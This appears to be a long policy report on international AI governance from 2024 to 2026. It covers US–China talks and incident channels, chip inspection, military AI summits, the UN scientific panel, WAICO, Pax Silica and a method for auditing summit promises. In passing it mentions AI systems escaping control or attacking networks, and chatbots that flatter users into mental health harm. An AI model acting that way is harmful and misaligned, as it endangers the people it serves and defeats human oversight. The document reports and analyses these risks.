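Suppose again that a country gets 4 for racing alone, but that inspectors have a two-in-three chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. The cheat then gets 4 one time in three and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 2. The honest country also does better, because it gets 1 two times in three instead of always getting 0. With both changes, restraint is the better choice if the other country is more than 25% likely to restrain itself. Inspectors do not have to be perfect, because any chance of detection above one in three makes restraint the better choice when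 the other country also restrains itself.

Chips are the easiest thing to inspect, because developers train frontier models on many thousands of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in which chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would later show inspectors a record of the training that accounted for the copy. Governments would track who owned large numbers of chips, so that nobody could train a large model on hardware unknown to inspectors.

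American export enforcement already needs some of the same information. The November rule makes data centres identify their users, and one of the Senate bills would have the Commerce Department track chips. The Megaspeed case suggests how difficult tracking chips is, since Singapore and Malaysia have had to investigate where servers went after they arrived. A register of chips would also miss better methods that let a developer build a strong model with fewer chips. China has a further reason to refuse, because it would be opening its data centres to a government that uses the same kind of information to deny it chips.

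### Incident channels and beliefs about danger

An incident channel lets one government warn the other quickly when an AI system does serious harm or escapes control. It does not change what racing pays, so it would not end a prisoner's dilemma. It matters more when the choice depends on trust. Suppose that racing alone pays 2 and China is 60% confident that the United States is restraining itself. An American system then attacks a Chinese network by accident, and China's confidence falls to 40%, which makes racing the better choice. A prompt and believable explanation might restore it. (A warning would be useful in either version to the engineers trying to stop the attack.)

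Changed beliefs about danger could do more. Suppose both governments came to think that a race by either country carried a 10% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 20 points. This would lower the average value of every outcome in which either country races by 2 points. Racing alone would then be worth 2 points instead of 4. Restraining alone would be worth −2, because the disaster would also harm the country that held back, and racing together would be worth −1. Restraint is again the better choice for a government that is more than 50% confident the other will show restraint. If the governments also believed that two racers doubled the danger, racing together would be worth −3, and restraint would be better whatever the other country did.

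Shared scientific work, such as the report that the governments at Bletchley Park asked for, matters more than its lack of legal force suggests, because evidence that persuaded the American and Chinese governments of the same danger could change what each wants to do, without inspectors or a treaty. But analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and CSIS says the Trump administration doubts the largest risks.

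### Where the example misleads

Companies rather than countries develop AI, and several of them compete inside each country. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were slowing down their development, while Trump played down the need to do so, so in a sense the United States was both slowing down and racing that month. Both governments are also divided internally, as the quarrel between the Treasury and the Commerce Department shows.

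The table also gives the two countries the same payoffs, although the United States is ahead. A pause would protect the American lead, and a slower American industry would help China catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in an essay that month and wrote that it would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep its chip controls and slow China's progress. The proposal looked like joint restraint in San Francisco, but in Beijing it looked like a request that China stay behind. ABC News reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

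Neither government knows the real payoffs, and each has to guess what the other believes. Trump's talk of winning suggests that he thinks the United States would gain a lot by racing alone. Xi's emphasis on human control suggests that he fears the danger more, but a country that is behind would also gain a competitive benefit from a slowdown. American officials cannot easily tell which motive is stronger.

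Finally, governments face this decision repeatedly, not just once as in the example, and one that cheats this year may face punishment the next. This makes restraint easier to sustain than it appears in the table, unless a lead in AI could become permanent, which would make later punishment much less of a deterrent. The governments can also restrain themselves on one danger while competing on everything else, and their talks have mostly attempted this.

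### Talks under Biden, official and unofficial

Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have discussed AI and national security for seven years in a Track II dialogue, meaning one between people who do not represent their governments. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a participant, said the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust. He argued that participants can test ideas that officials could not yet propose, because governments can deny any part in the outcome. He said both countries fear that terrorists or other non-state groups will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

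The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of the technology, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint text. Ryan Hass, who also takes part in the unofficial dialogue, called the Biden administration's only attempt at such talks "shambolic". He said diplomats had not prepared properly, so the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve.

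Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any sign of wanting to let a machine make that decision. They also did not specify how either country could check what the other's command system does. Still, both governments endorsed the same restriction on a particular military use of AI, which no summit in the AI series has achieved.

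### Trump and Xi in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they announced that official talks on AI would resume. The Chinese commerce ministry said officials held the first in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House published almost the same words on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater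 Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two versions side by side.

The two governments' texts differ slightly, even on what to call the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and stated that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, but his ministry's list does not include this.

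On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ministers made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, without China. Bessent also described the incident channel as a direct way to send alerts. Neither government has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

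The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November produced mostly spoken claims about AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) also points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

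| Meeting | Published in writing | Stated orally |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate accounts, no joint text | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments: human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments: an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Wang Yi: joint prevention of misuse |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: a plan to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general | Trump: "minimum guardrails". Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

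Written results deserve more weight, because officials on both sides have to approve the words and can later quote them to each other. Bessent had a reason to present the trip as a success, and a phrase such as "major military actions" leaves room for disagreement about what is major. His account may still be accurate, since it is close to what China had said for years about human control and to what both governments wrote in Lima about nuclear weapons.

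The Washington text is fairly substantial by the standard of the AI summits. It commits the two governments to a dialogue on a set date and a channel for incidents, whereas the New Delhi text contains no specific commitments. But these are commitments to talk, and neither government promised in Washington to build, test or withhold any model differently. The United States also tightened its chip controls before the next meeting. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

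### The summits on military AI

Governments have tried to agree on military uses of AI at a separate series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding "call to action". In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not endorse it.

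Reuters reported that 85 countries took part in the third summit, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, but only 35 endorsed the text. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. The text's 20 principles called for human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained free.

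Two weeks later both countries endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, which does not deal with military AI. The contrast supports the view that they sign when a text does not affect their competition. But the principle Bessent described in November resembles one his government had declined to endorse in A Coruña. Washington may have objected to the other principles, or to accepting any of them in a multilateral text. An oral understanding with Xi is also much easier to reinterpret than a published list. Kenya will host the fourth military AI summit in April 2027, two months before the AI summit in Geneva.

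### Whether the two powers have to agree first

Many people who work on AI policy think a deal between Washington and Beijing has to come before any useful global one. A rule that the main producers obeyed would cover most of the danger even if nobody else joined, which is similar to David Victor's argument for small climate clubs. Two governments can also trade chips for minerals, which a meeting of a hundred governments cannot do. Edelman expects talks between the United States and China to stay at the forefront because the two countries have "the most to gain and the most to lose". He doubts that international organisations could move fast enough, because national governments already struggle to.

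The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their agreement made the treaty possible, and it opened for signature the next year. Countries without nuclear weapons pressed for a commitment to negotiate on disarmament, which became the treaty's sixth article, so the treaty did more than stop new countries from acquiring the weapons.

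Other states also control things that a bilateral deal on AI would need. Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysian data centres, so inspectors working only in the United States and China could miss a good deal of computing power. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that are essential for producing the most advanced chips. Britain has experts who test frontier models, and governments that distrust each other's tests might accept results from a third country. None of these states can force the two powers to restrain themselves, but they could make cheating harder to hide, which is enough to change the best choice in the two-player example.

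Other governments can contribute less through pressure. Most wanted more safeguards in 2026 than Trump did, but he still rejected global rules at the UN and again in Shenzhen. Pressure may have had more effect on China, which seeks support among developing countries and does not want them to blame it for blocking progress. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argues in ABC News that the two presidents need only "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, not reach a formal agreement. Other governments and experts could then do technical work without waiting for a full bargain over chips.

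Neutral ground is the easiest thing for another country to provide. Switzerland hosted the official talks in May 2024, and members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue spoke together at a UN conference in Geneva two years later. The 2027 summit could bring American and Chinese officials together without either having to visit the other's capital. But Hass's account of the 2024 talks shows that a venue alone achieves little. If the Swiss want a better result, their diplomats will have to help the two sides settle an agenda before they arrive.

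## Negotiating in other organisations: the United Nations, WAICO, Pax Silica and the G20

A government that cannot get what it wants into an AI summit's text can take the same request to another organisation, and this affects what it will accept at the summit. China wants a central role for the United Nations and can find support for that in the General Assembly. The United States wants statements that praise innovation and create no new institutions. In 2026 it got such statements from a group it leads and from the G20, which it chaired.

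### How a second forum changes the bargaining

Political scientists call the practice forum shopping. Suppose a host and a guest government could agree on a text worth a combined 10 points to them, and both get nothing if they fail. Equally skilled negotiators would probably settle on 5 each. Now suppose a rival organisation offers the guest 4 points on condition that it stays out of the host's text. The guest will no longer accept less than 4, and an agreement with the host now adds only 6 points to what the two would have without it. If they share those 6 equally, the guest ends up with 7 and the host with 3.

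If the guest can instead join both organisations, it collects the 4 points anyway and bargains with the host over the 10 as before, so the host gets 5 and the guest 9. Both do better than when the guest has to choose. A host that demands loyalty therefore gets fewer points, and the demand makes sense only if the host values keeping the guest out of the rival organisation.

AI summits have never restricted which other forums a government can join, so governments can rarely use an alternative forum as a threat against the host. Alternative forums do make it easier to refuse a summit declaration, because a government that does not endorse it can still state its views elsewhere. They can also make it easier to concede, which may help to explain why China accepted a New Delhi text that did not mention the UN. By then the General Assembly had already created two UN bodies on AI, so a mention of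 the UN in the text probably mattered less to China than it would have in 2023.

The United States and China can each found an organisation and persuade dozens of countries to join it, but smaller states mostly choose among forums that others have built. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Japan and South Korea joined an American-led group early, despite growing doubts about American reliability, because the middle powers had built no framework of their own.

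### The UN resolution and the vote on the Scientific Panel

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Governments promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details, and in August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote.

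The governments still had differences. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core priorities. These were help with building skills and a real part in decisions. The European Union's speaker stressed the panel's scientific independence. CSIS found a tension between the two positions, since many Western governments wanted experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to have a say in choosing them.

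The United States let the AI resolution pass, although it was willing to stand alone that day. At the same meeting, its representative demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

The United States did object six months later, on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly considered the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay voted with the United States, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine's delegate explained that his government supported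 the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to a state-owned bank.

The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

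The word "regulate" fits the panel poorly, because the panel summarises existing research in an annual report and cannot make rules for anyone. The objection is stronger as a prediction that the panel's work will lead to regulation. The 2025 resolution also set up the dialogue, with the stated aim of strengthening global AI governance, so an official who opposes such governance has some reason to oppose the panel that will supply evidence for it.

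America's closest technology partners did not follow it. Australia, Israel and South Korea, all founding members of Pax Silica, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel. Britain's delegate asked the experts to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. China's delegate wanted them to treat help with building skills as a "core issue".

The New Delhi text was nearly finished two days before this vote, and the United States endorsed it the following week. The endorsement and the vote follow the same policy, which is to accept weak texts that the administration can influence and oppose institutions that it can't. In New Delhi, the United States could have declined to endorse the text if India had kept wording that American officials disliked, and the text created no body that would outlast the summit. In New York, the United States faced a panel that would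 work for three years, with members and findings it could not control, in an assembly where 117 governments could outvote it.

### The panel's first report and the Global Dialogue

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. They presented a preliminary report at the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also documented links between serious mental health harm and chatbots that flatter their users. It warned that once evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

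The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This should make it easier for governments that disagree about policy to use the report. It also leaves the recommendations to the dialogue, where those governments have to negotiate with each other.

The session took place on 6 and 7 July. The UN invited all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Discussions covered opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Like the AI summits, the dialogue leaves out military uses.

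The United States and China used it to present familiar positions. American officials argued that heavy regulation would prevent breakthroughs, while Chinese officials described their country's cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The EU's representative warned against a "race to the bottom" and asked for a credible scientific baseline.

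The most specific proposals came from the Secretary-General, António Guterres. He listed safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable electricity for every data centre by 2030. He could be this ambitious because no government had to accept his proposals. The dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, seem to have recognised this problem, saying that putting human rights into AI governance would take practical work as well as new declarations.

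The "Dialogue of Dialogues", an idea from Geneva, would give the UN a more modest role. Small coalitions of governments, companies and researchers would work on shared problems, such as detecting deepfakes, and the UN would connect them through a partnerships hub. Other countries could then adopt what worked. Chatham House thinks this could help countries make their technical rules compatible, but says the approach cannot constrain the United States or China.

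The dialogue's future is less secure than the panel's. The panel's experts serve until February 2029, but the Assembly has so far arranged only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor could give the dialogue little attention but cannot abolish it, because the Assembly created it. The New York session will take place about a month before the AI summit in Geneva, so a government that loses an argument in New York can try again in Geneva.

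### WAICO: China's own organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of the 29 founding countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, signed an agreement to create it on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters are in Shanghai.

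WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, which governments sign and then ratify, so its legal form is stronger than anything the AI summits have produced. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported on 9 November that China had become the first country to ratify the treaty. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, described the organisation as still being set up and said it would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South.

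It is much less clear what WAICO can do. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. In its account of the signing, China's foreign ministry did not explain how members will vote, who will pay, or whether a decision will bind a member that disagrees. Until members take decisions, the fact that WAICO was founded by treaty does not show how far they have agreed, because a treaty can bind governments to very little.

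Ten African and 12 Asian countries are among WAICO's founders. So are Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela from Latin America, and Belarus, Russia and Serbia from Europe. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to sign, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) lists Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for management and innovation in public services, among the representatives at the ceremony. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November it had 38 members.

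Neither India nor any G7 member has joined WAICO. JNS's *Does China’s world AI coalition change the global order?*, an opinion article, contrasts this with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier Chinese initiative that did attract G7 members. Many governments also visited Shanghai without signing. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference that week. Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige, although it may one day compete with the UN for governments' attention.

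Specialists disagree about China's aims for WAICO. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that organisations like WAICO train officials, set standards and build networks, and so gradually shape what other countries regard as normal. He fears that WAICO will make state control of information look like one acceptable model among several, and thinks Serbia's membership should worry the EU.

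Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO seems mostly to bring together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it may be a mistake to treat it mainly as a body that sets norms. She expects it to give China a dependable group of supporters at the UN and more openings for Chinese technology.

So far, the evidence fits Blablová's interpretation better than Caster's. China has announced training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather warning system, all of which it could have offered without a treaty. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July were harsher, describing WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Caster's concern would become more pressing if WAICO's members began to agree on technical standards, because a country that builds its public services to one set of standards cannot easily switch.

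Even if WAICO achieves little, it also helps China at AI summits. Chinese diplomats can now say that dozens of countries have joined an organisation based on equal access and respect for sovereignty. If a summit host proposes a text without those principles, China can pursue them through WAICO instead.

### Pax Silica: an American-led group for supply chains

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and computing power for AI. The seven founders were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, according to BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’*.

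India joined in February, during the New Delhi summit. Fortune saw this as a sign that relations with Washington had improved after a dispute over India's purchases of cheap Russian oil. The timing was useful for India, which had China's endorsement for the summit's text and American partnership on supply chains in the same week, without having to choose between them.

Ten more members joined at a meeting in Washington in late June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. France had at first opposed the EU's entry. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. Membership has since reached 25.

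Members join Pax Silica by signing a non-binding declaration, and the State Department coordinates the group. It has no published decision-making rules. Several participants in the Brookings discussion wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it lacked a public plan. They also said that many members wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models after the June embargo.

Pax Silica does have some money. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, including a system to verify where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs. Panama's ports will test the system first, and other members will adopt it if the trial works. The project is small by the AI industry's standards, but it would change how ships move through ports. No one can yet point to a similar practical effect of the New Delhi Declaration.

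In November 2026 ten of the 25 members, including the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chain security. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* quotes the *Financial Times* describing the declaration as an effort to "protect AI supply chains from China". The ten signatories may have wanted to go further than the rest, as at Bletchley Park, where ten countries and the EU supported model testing while a larger group supported only a warning.

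China's foreign ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, added that supply chains restricted to American allies would cost more, and cited a Spanish research institute's remark that the original Pax Silica declaration had no mechanism to carry it out. These points are reasonable but in tension, because a group too weak to matter could hardly do the damage to world trade that the newspaper fears.

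### The American letter and Kazakhstan's two memberships

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed the American statement on AI opportunity in June. The draft says that joining Pax Silica is a commitment, and that a country cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It also contains the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The draft is undated and mentions neither China nor WAICO. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

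Members can now belong to both Pax Silica and other groups, but the letter would make them choose. As in the earlier example, that would harm Washington as well as its partners, and it would make sense only if American officials cared a great deal about keeping countries out of WAICO. It would also attach conditions to a declaration that governments signed as non-binding. The drafters in New Delhi used the word "voluntary" to guard against this.

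Brookings points out that "duplicative" could cover much more than Chinese projects. The State Department might also apply the word to an effort by European countries, Japan and South Korea to pool their computing power and depend less on American companies.

So far the rule would affect only Kazakhstan. It is the only state in both groups, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the opening of the World AI Conference and spoke second, ahead of Guterres.

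Kazakhstan needs American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. An American company is developing a data centre there with a planned investment of $10 billion. Kazakhstan must also avoid offending China, which is its neighbour and also supplies parts of its AI systems.

Kazakhstan's uranium also gives it leverage. The country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium American civilian reactors received, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). If Washington expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, the supply chains the group exists to protect would lose an important member. A country with less to offer would find it harder to defend belonging to both organisations.

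RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported in September that Washington was signalling that dual membership might not be possible. The State Department had still not publicly adopted the draft's position, and Kazakhstan had not left either group. Its case is the best available test of whether the two groups are incompatible. Until WAICO's members take on duties that conflict with Pax Silica's, the objection is to Kazakhstan's association with those members.

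### The G20, BRICS and the countries in between

The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so most developing countries have no seat of their own. It decides by consensus, which means the United States and China can each block a text. The chair draws up the agenda and has some power over attendance. In November 2025 Trump announced that the United States, as chair for 2026, would not invite South Africa to that year's leaders' meeting.

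On 2 September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on new technologies. Representatives of China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain attended. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that the ministers agreed on pro-innovation policies, worker training, intellectual property, technical standards and investment in AI supply chains. The newspaper does not list safety among these subjects, although Canada had signalled beforehand that it wanted safety to get more attention.

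The statement is evidence that China and the United States can still accept the same general subjects when the chair leaves out institutions and controls. The newspaper presents it as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, but that reading fits poorly with China's agreement to it. Such agreement also settles little. The statement mentions intellectual property, yet six days later American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

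The G20's leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December and may repeat the ministers' language. Trump and Xi also expect to talk there.

India chaired BRICS in 2026, and the group's leaders included AI in their own New Delhi Declaration that September. BRICS has members on both sides of the divide between Pax Silica and WAICO. India and the United Arab Emirates also belong to Pax Silica, while Brazil, China, Indonesia, Iran and Russia also belong to WAICO. The table lists the memberships of some governments that a summit host has to deal with.

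| Government | Pax Silica | WAICO | G20 | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No | Yes |
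| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No | No |

India has used these forums more skilfully than most, agreeing to texts that suited the governments present at each. In July 2025 it joined a BRICS statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Seven months later it hosted a summit whose text left out the UN, and in the same week it signed up to an American supply chain group.

India also seems to avoid Chinese-led work on AI when it has little control over the result. It stayed out of WAICO. It belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group whose strongest members are China and Russia, but the AI declaration by the group's leaders, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, lists the leaders of nine countries, and India is not one of them.

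### Whether many forums divide governments or let some move ahead

The UN's scientific panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI around the world. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments could attend a G7 summit, a Pax Silica meeting, the Global Dialogue, two other UN conferences in Geneva and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A large foreign ministry can send different people to each, but a small one has to send the same few officials or miss some meetings, and it may then endorse texts it had no part in writing.

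Having many forums also weakens the incentive to compromise. When American officials can get a statement on opportunity from 34 friendly governments, they have less reason to make concessions for one in a forum that includes China. China has the same choice now that it has WAICO. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that the two groups would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. They also thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. A company in a country that trades with both would then have to build and test its product twice.

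The General Assembly can appoint the scientific panel's experts by majority vote, so they could start work despite the American objection. If an AI summit had needed to agree on the experts in February 2026, the United States could have refused to endorse the list, and a host eager for American support might well have dropped the idea. Instead, 117 governments went ahead, and American researchers and companies can still read the report. Chatham House argues that smaller coalitions can also avoid gridlock by developing standards that others adopt later.

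That argument works only if latecomers can join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued for starting with the most willing states, and assumed that the group would gradually admit others. WAICO is open to any country that signs, although China gives up little by allowing this when its main rivals don't want to sign. Pax Silica has grown quickly from seven members to 25. The draft American letter would make further growth harder, because any WAICO member would have to leave WAICO before joining Pax Silica.

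The forums also overlap more in subject than in membership. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that several of them had begun to discuss the same risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and lost jobs, partly because the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report cover these subjects. Even governments that never meet can use these sources as shared evidence. One participant thought the UN should act as the "conductor of an orchestra" and coordinate existing groups instead of inventing new frameworks.

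The harm done by this division depends on the subject. Thirty-eight countries can share training without the United States, and 25 can track chip shipments without China. Neither group can do much about a dangerous frontier model, because each leaves out one of the two countries most likely to build it. Both powers take part in the UN, the G20 and the AI summits, but the texts they both accepted there in 2026 were mild. The participants in July expected little from the UN on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as what to do when a published open-weight model turns out to be dangerous. No forum can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the countries running it may belong to WAICO, to Pax Silica or to neither.

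## Checking what was done after the summit

Hosts announce a summit's results on its last day, before anyone has had time to keep a promise. Few people check a year later what governments did.

### A procedure in four steps

Anyone with the text of a declaration and some patience can check it as follows:

1. Copy out each sentence in which governments undertake to do something, leaving out general statements about AI.
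2. Write down who has to act and by when.
3. Look for public evidence of action after the summit, such as a law, a budget, a new team or a published report.
4. Ask whether the government would have done the same without the summit.

The first step removes nearly all of the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments use "will" only once. The second step often shows that a promise commits "we" but no particular government. A press release that repeats the promise does not count as evidence at the third step.

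The last step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit. It helps to compare governments that endorsed a promise with those that didn't. Suppose 60% of the governments that endorsed a promise to fund AI training funded it within a year, and 50% of the others did too. The promise then seems to explain only the 10-point difference. Even that may overstate its effect, since governments that already planned such training had more reason to endorse the promise. But the comparison could also understate the summit's effect, because a summit can influence governments that don't endorse its text.

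The table applies the procedure to three results of different strength.

| | Access to AI, New Delhi 2026 | Risk thresholds, Seoul 2024 | Expert report, Bletchley Park 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments said | Wider access is important | They would work out when a model's risks become severe | They wanted a shared report on the science of AI risks |
| Who had to act | Nobody in particular | 27 countries and the EU, jointly | Britain as organiser, Yoshua Bengio as chair |
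| By when | No date | The Paris summit, February 2025 | The next summit, May 2024 |
| Evidence | American and Chinese offers of money and training; an 18-day American embargo | No shared thresholds | An interim version in May 2024; full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
| Likely without the summit? | Yes | Nothing to explain | Probably not with so many governments involved |
| Level reached | Wording | Commitment, not kept | Conduct, by most of the governments |

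The sentence on access is too vague to test. The United States and China both offered help to developing countries in 2026, but their export and aid policies predated the declaration. The report did best because one person had the job of producing it, Britain supplied the staff, and the next summit served as a deadline.

### The report continued without American support

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report found better performance across many models and heavy investment in AI agents, according to *International AI Safety Report published*, a note by the British law firm Wiggin. The United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one, although Bengio told *Time* magazine that American officials had commented on earlier drafts. It is unclear whether they disliked the contents or did not want to join another international project.

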